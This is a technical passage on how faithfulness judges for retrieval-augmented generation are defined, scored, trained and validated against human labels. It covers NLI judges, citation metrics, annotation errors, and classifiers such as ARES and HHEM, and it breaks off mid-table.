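An automated judge needs a version of this test that a model can compute. The usual choice is textual entailment, the question whether one text implies another. In the standard form of the task, called natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two texts and picks one of three labels. If R is the context and s a statement from the answer, the labels are:

- Entailment: R implies s, written R ⊨ s. Answer A is an example.
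- Contradiction: R implies that s is false, written R ⊨ ¬s. Answer D, with its 14 days, is an example.
- Neutral: R implies neither. The claim about free shipping in answer B is an example.

Only entailment counts as faithful. A judge that looks only for contradictions will catch answer D but pass answer B.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, use this notation to separate faithfulness from correctness. Here R is a short reference answer:

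- The answer is unfaithful if it contains any claim s for which R ⊭ s, meaning that R doesn't imply s.
- The answer is incorrect if it contains any claim s for which R ⊨ ¬s, or any specific factual claim that is false.

The two tests give different results when an answer is right and adds a true detail that the reference lacks. (The second test also assumes that the reference is right. With last year's page as R, it would mark the true 30-day answer incorrect.)

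The researchers labelled 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for correctness, consulting outside sources where necessary. They then had language models judge the same answers with two prompts. With a prompt based on faithfulness to the reference, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers written by the small model Mistral-7B, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.02. With a prompt that allowed true additions to the reference, GPT-5.4 flagged only 40 of those answers, and its kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.71, apparently because it had applied the faithfulness prompt more loosely.

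Under the first prompt, GPT-5.4 applied a strict standard of faithfulness, while the human labels measured something else, so its scores don't necessarily show that it was a bad judge. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for RAG, where the context is much fuller than a reference answer of a few words. Their result mainly shows that two strong models can give very different scores when the prompt leaves the standard vague.

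### Hard cases

Many disputes are about how much outside knowledge a reader may bring to the context. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus collects his sixth green jacket. A summary of the article says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers will find this claim fully supported only if they know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket.

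Ding and colleagues classify a sentence as Out-Dependent if the source text doesn't imply it alone but does when combined with world knowledge. In a set of 2,044 summary sentences, about 9% were Out-Dependent, averaged over the models that wrote them. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were plainly unfaithful. Whether a judge counts Out-Dependent sentences as faithful can therefore change a score as much as the outright errors do.

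The Out-Dependent class is perhaps too broad for RAG. If another page confirms that the shop pays for return shipping, the claim about free shipping in answer B becomes Out-Dependent too, although the context doesn't mention shipping. Developers will usually want to let a model interpret the context but not add facts to it. Some knowledge has to be allowed in any case, because even answer A relies on the reader knowing that laptops are electronics. Ding and colleagues treat such knowledge of word meanings as part of the document.

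Inference raises a similar problem. Rashkin and colleagues describe a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and an answer that gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the question concerns the cinema versions. Their definition allows arithmetic and other reasoning over several passages, so the answer can count as supported by the source.

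Other judges differ in how much inference they allow. The prompt that *FaithLens* (2025) uses to test language models as judges accepts a statement that the document strongly implies but doesn't state. The faithfulness score in *RAGVUE* requires names and dates to match the context exactly. If a customer bought a laptop on 3 March, an assistant might reply that the last day to return it is 2 April. The *FaithLens* prompt would probably accept this reply, but *RAGVUE* might well reject it because 2 April doesn't appear in the policy. Exact matching is a sensible way to catch invented dates, but it is less suitable for a system that calculates deadlines than for one that quotes them.

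An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. "You can return a laptop within 30 days" uses only information from the policy, but it omits the condition about the receipt and so misleads a customer who has lost theirs. Rashkin and colleagues count an answer as not fully attributable if it misrepresents the source by omitting important context. The answer can still leave out details that don't change the meaning of the rest, such as the rule on opened software. They borrow a useful check from journalism, which is to ask whether the person who wrote the source would accept the answer as a fair account of it.

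Hedges need the same care. If a source quotes an expert who believes that AI could match human intelligence in five years, an answer that drops "could" makes a stronger claim than the source supports. The judge can also drop a hedge when it splits an answer into claims, so Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, in *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, tell the model that extracts claims to keep any hedging. Adding a hedge is less serious but can still misrepresent a source. For example, "You might have 30 days" gives the customer a doubt that the shop's policy doesn't justify.

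The easiest way for a system to be faithful is to copy its source verbatim. Rashkin and colleagues tested summaries of 200 news articles. Among the summaries that raters could understand, 99.4% were attributable to the article when the system copied whole sentences, compared with 87.2% when a system wrote its own. Only 54.1% of the reference summaries, taken from highlights by the articles' own journalists, were attributable. The journalists sometimes included facts from outside the article, such as a football club's place at the bottom of the league.

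A copied or nearly copied answer may also fail to address the question. One system, asked in what era the British invasion in music happened, listed the Beatles, the Kinks and other bands. Raters correctly marked the reply as attributable, because the source named those bands. Answer C, about opened software, has the same fault. Copying also doesn't guarantee a fair account of the source. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) lists ways in which sentences copied out of context can mislead, for example when a summary begins with "that's why" and leaves out the reason.

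Contradictory passages are harder to judge because the definition doesn't settle these cases. Suppose the context contains this year's page and last year's. The new page supports "30 days" and contradicts "45 days", and the old page does the reverse. Formal logic doesn't help, because contradictory premises imply every statement. Ding and colleagues avoided the problem by removing documents that contradicted themselves, but a RAG developer can't rely on the retriever to do that.

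One of the judges Tran and colleagues built compares each claim with every retrieved document and keeps the highest support score. It would therefore pass both "30 days" and "45 days", because a contradicting page doesn't lower the score. The safest faithful answer reports the conflict: "One page gives 30 days and another gives 45." If the pages are dated, the answer can also identify the newer one. A judge needs an explicit rule for such cases, and the most useful one for a shop seems to be penalising an answer that omits the conflict.

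A refusal such as "I can't help with that" contains no claims to check, so it is faithful by default. But a score that divides supported claims by all claims is then 0/0. Tran and colleagues assign 0 when the model extracts no claims, which gives a harmless refusal the same score as a wholly invented answer. It is better to leave such replies out of the faithfulness average and judge separately whether the refusal was right. A reply such as "These pages don't give a return period" does make a claim about the context, so the judge can check it.

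### Whole answers, sentences, claims and words

Two judges that agree about every detail of an answer may still score it differently because they count different units. In the following answer, only the part about shipping lacks support from the context, which is the current policy: "You can return a laptop within 30 days with a receipt, and shipping is free. Opened software is not refundable."

| Unit | Units the context supports | Score |
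|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Claim | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Word | 17 of 20 | 0.85 |

The answer makes four claims: the customer can return a laptop within 30 days, the return requires a receipt, shipping is free, and opened software is not refundable. The claim-level score depends on how the judge splits the answer. If it treats the first two claims as one, the context supports two claims out of three and the score falls to 0.67.

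*RAGVUE* scores claims in this way:

strict faithfulness = (supported claims) / (supported claims + unsupported claims)

A claim with only partial support counts as unsupported. The formula helps developers find errors because they can look up each claim that failed. But a system can raise its score by adding supported claims without correcting the unsupported ones. If the answer above included four more correct facts from the policy, its score would rise from 0.75 to 0.88, but it would still lead the customer to expect free shipping.

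Whole-answer scores have the opposite weakness, because they penalize long answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with three claims passes 86% of the time and an answer with ten claims only 60%. Whole-answer scores are reasonable if the shop wants to know how often customers see an error, but less helpful for comparing a terse system with a thorough one.

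Rashkin and colleagues judged whole answers partly because statements that are each supported can mislead in combination. For example, if a policy allows electronics to be returned within 30 days with a receipt but gives no refunds for opened software, an answer might say, "Opened software is not refundable. You can return it within 30 days with a receipt." Each sentence closely follows the policy, but "it" now refers to opened software instead of electronics. A judge that checks the sentences separately, without working out what "it" means, may pass both.

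Marking the exact words that lack support gives the most detail, but the choice of which words to mark can be arbitrary. If the judge includes "and" in the unsupported part of the example, the score drops from 0.85 to 0.80. The number of marked words also doesn't reflect the harm, since a harmful error can be a single word, as in answer D.

Datasets for testing judges differ in which units of text they label. Of the 11 that Ding and colleagues compare, five have labels for sentences, three for spans or single words, two for whole responses and one for citations. Scores from different datasets therefore aren't directly comparable, even if they are all called faithfulness.

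### Citation support

Many RAG systems attach citations to their sentences so that users can check them. Citation support is a narrower test than faithfulness because the cited passage itself must support the sentence. Suppose the context contains a shop's returns policy and its opening hours, and the model gives an answer that the returns policy supports but cites the opening hours. The answer is faithful, but the citation does not help users check it.

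Two of the judges that Tran and colleagues describe should score an answer very differently when the retrieved documents support its sentences but its citations point to the wrong documents. Attribution Score keeps the best match among all retrieved documents, so it should be close to 1. Citation Accuracy uses an NLI model to check each sentence against its first available citation, so it should be 0. Citation Accuracy also ignores sentences with no citation, so an answer with one well-cited sentence and nine uncited ones can score 1.

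Bad citations used to be common in commercial products. Tran and colleagues quote a 2023 study of generative search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang. In that study, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). The RAG track at TREC uses weighted versions of both measures.

TREC assessors give one of three grades to each pair of a sentence and its cited passage. The three examples, from Upadhyay and colleagues, all concern the document on college scholarships, integration and the business of sport.

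| Grade | Weight | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 1 | The passage supports all the information in the sentence | Sport's impact on society includes pay, inclusion, culture and business |
| Partial support | 0.5 | The passage supports some of it | Jackie Robinson's breakthrough still resonates, but racial inequality remains a concern |
| No support | 0 | The passage supports none of it | COVID-19 disrupted training and sponsorship |

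The fully supported sentence mostly repeats the user's request. A system can evidently get a full support score with a safe, general statement, so evaluations need to measure completeness as well as citation support.

The scale also has no grade for contradiction. If answer D cites the current policy, the passage supports its claims that returns are possible and require a receipt, but not its 14-day deadline. This is partial support under the definitions, so answer D earns 0.5, the same score as answer B, which gives the right deadline.

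The two scores add up the same weights and divide by different totals:

weighted precision = (sum of weights) / (number of judged citations)

weighted recall = (sum of weights) / (number of sentences in the answer)

Thakur and colleagues illustrate them with a three-sentence answer. The first sentence has partial support from its citation, the second has full support, and the third has no citation.

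- Weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75
- Weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

An uncited sentence lowers recall, even if the context supports it, because a user has no citation to follow. It does not change precision. One system in the 2024 track had a precision of 0.698 and a recall of 0.445, which suggests that more than a third of its sentences had no citation.

The track checks only the first citation for each sentence. The organisers chose this so that assessors could cover more questions, and they kept it in 2025. Each cited sentence therefore contributes exactly one judged citation, so precision and recall are identical whenever every sentence has a citation. Precision is supposed to discourage systems from citing too much, but a sentence with one good citation followed by 19 irrelevant ones gets full marks.

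Checking only one citation can also penalise a sentence that needs two, such as one stating a return period that depends on both passages about class B goods. A careful system would cite both, but neither fully supports the sentence by itself, so grading the second separately wouldn't help. Thakur and colleagues tried showing GPT-4o several cited passages at once, but had the impression that it judged better with one at a time. They left the scoring of multiple citations to future work.

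## Human labels as the standard

People must apply definitions of relevance and faithfulness to actual answers before those definitions can be used to test a judge. These annotators miss things and interpret their instructions differently, so the gold labels contain errors that affect every judge's score.

### How people make gold labels

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a fairly careful labelling procedure. They hired annotators through a professional vendor at $25 an hour, and all had degrees in English, communications or a related subject. Each annotator saw the context beside answers from six models and marked the words that the context didn't support. Two people labelled every answer independently, and a third review followed when their labels differed considerably.

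Less careful labelling can be almost worthless. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers with minimal qualifications whether short texts were consistent with their sources. The workers' agreement with each other was barely better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.07, even though the researchers had rejected the worst work.

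Annotators also need rules for awkward cases. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, include the instructions for their collection, TRIVIA+. Annotators give each sentence one of four labels: supported, contradicted, not mentioned, or supplementary (a remark such as "this is based on the article"). They may accept paraphrase and arithmetic, and they may look up general terms, but they may not look up facts about particular people or events. If an article mentions only "Docter", a sentence in the answer that calls him the chief creative officer of Pixar is labelled "not mentioned".

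When annotators disagree, the label depends on the rule for combining their votes. For part of TRIVIA+, two people labelled each sentence, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes simpler rules for two older collections of news summaries. In QAGS-C, a sentence passes if two of three experts accept it. In SummEval, a summary passes only if all three experts give it the top score for consistency, so a two-to-one split fails.

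Most of the cost of human labeling is reading time. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, needed about four minutes to check one disputed claim against its document. At that speed, two labels for each of RAGTruth's 17,790 answers would take about 2,400 hours and cost about $59,000 at $25 an hour.

### The main collections

Researchers often test faithfulness judges on RAGTruth, TRIVIA+, FaithBench or LLM-AggreFact. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, which merges ten earlier datasets into one format.

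| Collection | Size | Who wrote the text | Labels | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 17,790 answers | Six models from 2023 | Word spans, four types of error | 91.8% on answers, 78.8% on spans |
| FaithBench | 660 summaries at first | Ten models available in 2024 | Word spans: benign, questionable or unwanted | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58 to 0.75 |
| LLM-AggreFact | About 13,000 test claims | Many models, and Wikipedia editors | Supported or unsupported | No single figure |
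| TRIVIA+ | 3,224 answers | Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model | Sentences, four labels | Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 |

The agreement figures aren't directly comparable, because Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, as kappa does, but RAGTruth's percentages don't. Since 43% of RAGTruth's answers contain an error, 91.8% agreement on whole answers corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.83.

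RAGTruth separates words that conflict with the source from words that have no basis in it, and grades each as evident or subtle. In one example, the source reports that most of 500 injured people reached Kathmandu by road, but the model's response has them airlifted, which is an evident conflict. In another, a recipe's "onions" become "cooked onions", a subtle baseless addition. Developers can use these labels to check whether a judge finds the right words. They also still use the collection for new detectors, as in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

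Only a third of the responses in RAGTruth answer questions. The rest are news summaries and descriptions of restaurants and bars written from structured data. The descriptions make up more than half of the responses with errors, so they heavily influence a judge's overall score. For developers of question-answering systems, the score on the question-answering part alone is more useful.

*FaithBench* collects hard cases. It ran five detectors on summaries from ten models and kept passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Most passages have fewer than 400 words. Eleven annotators, most of them experts on hallucination, then labelled the summaries. The collection later grew to 75 articles with ten summaries each, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). The collection can distinguish between judges that do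 equally well on easy material, but it can't show how often a model makes errors in normal use. It also puts the five detectors that chose the cases at a particular disadvantage, since at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree.

LLM-AggreFact has the widest range, including news, meetings, medical material and answers from search engines. Each item pairs one document with one claim, usually a sentence. This format works only if a single document can settle the claim and the sentence makes sense alone. It therefore can't test whether a judge can combine the two passages about class B goods, or notice that "it" refers to the wrong product. When the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite sentences to stand alone, between 11% and 57% of the claims changed, depending on the dataset. The collection has no single agreement figure because each dataset had its own annotators and instructions.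 *Verify with Caution* (2025), which relies on the collection, acknowledges assuming that these labels are accurate and leave little room for ambiguity.

TRIVIA+ tests long contexts, which average 9,300 characters and reach 94,000, whereas none in RAGTruth's question-answering part exceeds about 2,800. To get more errors for the money they spent, Chen and colleagues chose questions where the commercial model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference. This filter would exclude an error like answer D, which copies the reference except for one number, if the commercial model made it, but the other two models could still make such errors on the remaining questions. They found that detectors did about equally well across different levels of overlap.

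Long documents are hard for people too. After two rounds of training, individual TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77% of the time, and labels on which two annotators agreed were right 89% of the time. In the final dataset, annotators labeled 40% of answers with short contexts as unfaithful, compared with 28% of those with long contexts. The questions also differ between the two groups, so the gap may be real, but annotators may have missed more errors when the context was long.

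### Natural and planted errors

All four collections contain errors that models made while trying to do the task. Labelling these errors takes a lot of work because annotators have to read many good answers to find the bad ones. Adding errors deliberately takes less work. A researcher can change "30 days" to "14 days" in answer A, or instruct a model to write a false answer. HaluEval, a 2023 collection, uses false answers that GPT-3.5 wrote in this second way.

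Detectors do much better on planted errors. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on part of each collection and tested it on the rest. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, 0.67 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.66 on TRIVIA+. Some of the gap arises because HaluEval has a larger share of unfaithful answers (half), which makes a high F1 easier to reach. But the gap remains on a measure that doesn't depend on that share, the chance that the detector ranked an unfaithful answer as more suspicious than a faithful one. This was 0.999 on HaluEval, 0.87 on RAGTruth and 0.78 on TRIVIA+.

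The likely reason is that a model told to invent something writes differently from a model that makes a mistake. When the researchers plotted numerical representations of the answers, HaluEval's planted errors were separate from its good answers, while the natural errors in the other collections were mixed in with the good ones. A trained detector can therefore learn to recognize invented answers without comparing them with the context. A prompted judge, which had no HaluEval examples to learn from, showed a much smaller gap (F1 of 0.83 on HaluEval and 0.69 on TRIVIA+).

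Planting an error doesn't guarantee a correct label either. The model may fail to write anything false, and the answers labeled good may contain natural errors that nobody checked for. Planted errors are still a reasonable way to test a specific skill, such as noticing a changed number, but a high score on them is weak evidence that a judge will catch natural errors.

### Rechecking labels with a model's help

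Rechecking every label would cost as much as making them, so researchers use language models to find labels that may be wrong. Nahum and colleagues had four models, each with four prompts, relabel 640 texts from four datasets. Two experts then examined the texts where the models' combined label differed from the original, without seeing either label.

The experts found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. In one case, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the original annotators had marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as unsupported. With the corrected labels, GPT-4's measured accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. Still, the experts sided with the models in fewer than half of the disputes, about 84 of 182 (46%), based on the published percentages.

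Atasoy and colleagues took a similar approach in 2026 but showed people the models' verdicts. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked all 235 summaries in QAGS-C. Each model gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words it found. In 41 cases, at least one model's verdict differed from the original label. Two of the researchers reviewed these cases independently, though both could see the original label and both models' reasons, and then discussed the cases where they disagreed.

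| Who disagreed with the original label | Summaries | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 12 | 1 |
| Gemini alone | 8 | 6 |
| Both models | 21 | 15 |
| Total | 41 | 22 |

In QAGS-C, 22 labels changed, or 9.4% of the total, based on counts derived from the published percentages. Sixteen of them changed from faithful to unfaithful. After these changes, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. On SummEval, the reviewers examined only the first 100 of 242 disputed summaries and changed 78 labels. QAGS-C is the better guide because the study's accuracy figures for all of SummEval are partly extrapolated and don't match what those 100 cases imply.

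The models' reasons may have anchored the reviewers. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons can influence decisions. A fluent reason with a quotation is persuasive, and the reviewers had no previous experience of labelling hallucinations and used their own definitions of the term. The voting rule also favoured the models. If the two reviewers couldn't agree, the majority of five votes decided (theirs, the two models' and the original label), so the models always won when they agreed with each other.

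When both models opposed the original label, the reviewers sided with them 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval, compared with 46% for the experts in the earlier study who saw no labels. This fits the objection but doesn't prove it, because the earlier study used older models and different datasets. The models' reasons may also have helped the reviewers notice real errors. Even the experts who labelled FaithBench missed errors, and their agreement was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round, before they discussed their labels. Researchers could separate help from anchoring by showing the models' reasons to a random half of the reviewers. A simpler safeguard is to have everyone record a verdict before seeing the reasons.

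Rechecking only disputed labels introduces another bias, even when the models' verdicts are hidden. If the original annotators and the models missed the same error, nobody rechecks that label, and the models' verdict counts as correct. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, every correction moved a label towards the models' combined verdict, so its measured accuracy could only rise. Rechecking a random sample of undisputed labels would show roughly how many shared errors remain.

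### When careful people disagree

Some disputed labels are ambiguous rather than wrong. Seo and colleagues took 1,749 claims from 14 collections, including LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth, and used models to pick out 344 for people to check. The models were wrong about 68 of these, and the annotators judged 117 to be mislabelled and 159 ambiguous. These last two groups make up 16% of the sample. The researchers warn against applying this figure to the full collections, because they had already filtered out unclear claims and balanced the labels. The annotators also saw a model's reasoning, so anchoring may have affected the counts.

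Some disagreements come from mistakes, such as overlooking a sentence in a long document. These cases have a right answer, and annotators can usually find it by looking again. In Nahum and colleagues' study, agreement between two experts rose from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.85 after they discussed their differences. Most of their disagreements were apparently mistakes or misunderstandings, although one expert may sometimes have given in to the other.

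Vague instructions cause disagreements that rechecking can't settle. If a source gives 1000.3 and the answer gives 1,000, somebody has to decide whether rounding is allowed. RAGTruth has a similar problem with blank fields. If a restaurant's listing has nothing under Wi-Fi and the model writes that there is no Wi-Fi, the annotators mark an error but add a tag, so that users with a different rule can ignore it. The choice of rule changes how the models compare. In these business descriptions, GPT-4 has 354 marked spans and GPT-3.5 has 384, but without the tagged spans GPT-4 has 145, less than half of GPT-3.5's 315.

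Even with clear instructions, people still disagree about what a sentence implies or how much an omission misleads. FaithBench has a "questionable" label for cases where the verdict may depend on who is asked, and a "benign" label for additions that a reader would accept. Its annotators discussed their differences but could keep their own judgments. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75 for the clear classes, "consistent" and "unwanted", and fell to 0.58 when "questionable" became a separate class and "benign" counted as consistent.

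In such cases, a single gold label records whichever opinion won the vote. That may be fine if one person at a shop decides what customers may be told, because the judge then has a definite standard to match. For a public benchmark, it seems better to publish the individual votes so users can see which votes were close.

### The highest agreement a judge can reach

Wrong labels limit the score of even a perfect judge. If the 22 corrections to QAGS-C are right, a judge that made no mistakes would have agreed with only 213 of the 235 original labels, or 90.6%. More generally, suppose a judge gives the correct yes-or-no verdict on a share a of answers, and a share e of the gold labels is wrong. If their mistakes are independent, then:

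measured agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second term covers answers where the judge and the label are both wrong and so agree. With 10% of labels wrong, a judge that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. Label errors lower both scores and shrink the gap between the judges from five percentage points to four.

In practice, the judge's mistakes may not be independent of those in the labels, and shared mistakes can push the measured score above the judge's true accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing TRIVIA+'s human labels with a language model's verdicts, which were about 75% accurate. A prompted judge agreed with those verdicts 93% of the time but with the human labels only 74%.

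Real differences of opinion set another limit. If a share pᵢ of careful people would call answer i faithful, a judge that gives one verdict can agree with at most the larger group. Its highest possible agreement with a randomly chosen person, averaged over n answers, is:

highest agreement = (1/n) × Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

Suppose everyone agrees about 80 of 100 answers, and people split 60 to 40 on each of the other 20. A judge's average agreement with a randomly chosen person can then be at most 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 92%. A judge that scores higher against one person's labels has matched that person's opinions, perhaps by luck.

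A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being any better than a careful reader, so agreement between two people is not the upper limit that researchers often treat it as. Suppose annotators choose between two labels, make independent mistakes and are right 77% of the time, like those for TRIVIA+. Two of them would agree on only 65% of answers, while a perfect judge would agree with either one on 77%. The perfect judge would agree with the majority vote of three such annotators on 87% of answers, because that vote would be right 87% of the time.

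Comparisons between people and GPT-4o, such as TREC's, are easier to interpret when a second person has labelled some of the same items. A developer with money for 300 labels could have one person label 200 answers and a second person independently label 100 of them. If the two disagree, they should first check whether one of them missed something, then whether the instructions need another rule. If neither explains the disagreement, the developer can report the judge's results on those answers separately.

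## Classifiers trained to judge

Developers can use labelled examples to train a judge as well as to test one. A trained classifier is usually far smaller than the model that writes the answers. Most faithfulness classifiers were developed from natural language inference models.

### Scoring one sentence

Take answer B, "You can return a laptop within 30 days with a receipt, and shipping is free," and suppose the retriever has fetched the returns policy and the shop's opening hours. A typical entailment classifier scores the sentence like this:

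1. The program cuts the context into chunks short enough for the model. Here the policy is one chunk and the opening hours are another.
2. It joins each chunk to the sentence, with a special marker between them, and gives the model the combined text.
3. The model outputs a raw score z for each label. For the policy chunk, suppose these are −0.5 for entailment, 2.0 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction.
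4. The program converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
5. It keeps the highest entailment probability from any chunk and compares it with a threshold, usually 0.5.

The formula for step 4 is:

p(entailment) = e^(z_entailment) / (e^(z_entailment) + e^(z_neutral) + e^(z_contradiction))

For the policy chunk, this gives 0.61 / (0.61 + 7.39 + 0.37) = 0.07. The opening hours would score close to 0, so the sentence gets 0.07 and fails. This score is the model's estimate of the chance that the context supports the whole sentence, not the share of the sentence that the context supports.

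Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) noticed in *SummaC* that entailment models did badly on whole documents because they had been trained on pairs of sentences. Chunking each document into sentences and combining the scores gave a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of summaries, about 5 points better than earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that the judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

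Later classifiers use longer chunks. AlignScore (2023) uses chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024). But if the two passages about class B goods fall in different chunks, neither chunk alone supports the 30-day claim, and the highest score stays low. Cutting the context short is even riskier. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) keeps only 400 words of context to fit its entailment model's 512-token limit. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) instead trains a detector on the entire context, because truncation can remove the evidence unnoticed.

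AlignScore averages its sentence scores, so a high-scoring sentence can hide an unsupported one. If answer B continued with "Opened software is not refundable", and that sentence scored 0.97, the average would be 0.52 and the answer would pass despite the free shipping claim. Using the lowest sentence score instead would make it fail.

The threshold of 0.5 is only a convention. In *MiniCheck*, choosing a threshold for each dataset raised the balanced accuracy of one version of SummaC from 62.1% to 71.3%, but that of the paper's own classifier only from 74.7% to 75.1%. Developers need labelled examples from their own domain to choose a threshold well.

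### How ARES trains its judges

ARES trains new classifiers for each document collection. The developer supplies the passages, at least five example questions with answers, and about 150 or more human labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. FLAN-T5 XXL, an open language model, writes a question and an answer from a passage. From the shop's policy it might write "How long do customers have to return electronics?" and "30 days, with a receipt."
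2. The program searches the collection with the question, and drops it unless its own passage comes first. This should remove vague questions such as "What are the rules?"
3. The program adds negative examples, half weak and half strong.
4. The researchers fit three copies of DeBERTa-v3-large, a model with 304 million parameters, to judge context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance. Each copy receives the question, passage and answer together and outputs yes or no. Training stops after three passes through the data without improvement on the human labels.

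| Judge | Weak negative | Strong negative |
|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | A random passage, such as the opening hours | Another passage from the same document, such as the rules on return postage |
| Faithfulness and answer relevance | An answer written for another passage, such as "The shop opens at nine" | A contradictory answer that FLAN-T5 writes on request, such as "14 days, with a receipt" |

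If a document has only one passage, the program draws the strong negative from the ten most similar passages in the collection. The trained classifiers score a sample of each RAG system's output, and a statistical correction adjusts the average scores using the human labels.

The choice of negatives has side effects. The answer "14 days" addresses the question but counts as a negative for answer relevance, so that classifier partly learns to judge correctness. The faithfulness classifier is trained on contradictions and misplaced answers, but not on answers that are correct except for one invented addition, like answer B. Another passage from the same document may well repeat the 30-day rule, and the program then labels a relevant passage irrelevant.

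### How well ARES ranks systems

To test the rankings on systems of known quality, the researchers built nine mock systems for each of six public datasets by mixing right and wrong passages or answers. The systems' success rates ranged from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. The researchers compared ARES with RAGAS, an open-source toolkit that prompts a language model with fixed instructions, and with GPT-3.5 prompted with examples. The table shows the results averaged over the six datasets. Accuracy is the share of individual verdicts that were correct, and tau measures how closely each method's ranking of the systems matches the true ranking.

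| Judge | Context relevance: accuracy | Context relevance: tau | Answer relevance: accuracy | Answer relevance: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 23% | 0.87 | 74% | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples, corrected | 75% | 0.82 | 73% | 0.90 |
| ARES classifiers, uncorrected | 83% | 0.88 | 88% | 0.89 |
| ARES, corrected | 83% | 0.92 | 88% | 0.92 |

ARES is more accurate than RAGAS by 59.9 percentage points on context relevance (the paper's introduction gives 59.3) and 14.4 on answer relevance. The context relevance figure is misleading. The mock systems succeed 80% of the time on average, so a judge that called every passage relevant would score about 80%, just below ARES. RAGAS scored far below that, even though GPT-3.5, the model it uses, reached 75% with different instructions. RAGAS's context score therefore probably measured something other than the yes-or-no label.

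RAGAS also ranked systems on context relevance almost as well as the ARES classifiers alone, scoring 0.87 against their 0.88. Most of ARES's lead there came from the correction, which RAGAS didn't receive.

The mock systems also favour ARES because their wrong passages came from the same Wikipedia document or a random one, which is nearly how ARES chooses its training negatives. Real retrievers make subtler mistakes. In a second test of ten real systems, most of them combinations of three retrievers and three writer models, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average tau of 0.91 for context relevance and 0.97 for answer relevance. This is better evidence, although an answer counted as correct whenever it contained the reference answer.

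None of the six datasets had human labels for unfaithful answers, so the researchers tested faithfulness only on two parts of the attribution data from Rashkin and colleagues. ARES estimated that 47.8% of the dialogue replies were faithful (the true share was 45.8%) and that 83.5% of the news summaries were (the true share was 85.9%). Both estimates were close, but each relied on 200 human labels. The classifier judged individual dialogue replies correctly 62.5% of the time and individual news summaries correctly 84.0% of the time, slightly below the 85.9% it would have scored by calling every summary faithful.

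The researchers also tested classifiers on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. Accuracy stayed above 80% in nine of twelve tests and fell to between 22.6% and 29.1% in the other three. A judge that rejected everything would score about 20%, so the classifiers in those three tests probably rejected nearly everything. Even then, with 300 human labels for the correction, tau never fell below 0.78. The method failed on larger shifts. Classifiers trained on English questions from Google searches reached a tau of only 0.33 on other languages, 0.28 on program code and 0.38 on a task that involved extracting entities instead of passages.

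### Ready-made classifiers

Most developers would rather download a judge than train one. Vectara, which sells a RAG platform, offers the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which scores each text from 0 to 1 and treats anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. The small open version has 110 million parameters. Vectara keeps most training details confidential but discloses that the data included RAGTruth's training set. A commercial version scores the models on the company's public leaderboard.

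Vectara has a stake in the comparison between classifiers and prompted judges. Its *HHEM 2.1* argues that prompted judges are slow and expensive, and that a language model judging a similar model may create an "echo chamber". *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a later paper by the company's own researchers, reports less favorable figures. The table gives balanced accuracy when each judge reads a whole summary at once.

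| Judge | Older news summaries (AggreFact) | RAGTruth summaries | Meeting summaries (TofuEval) | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
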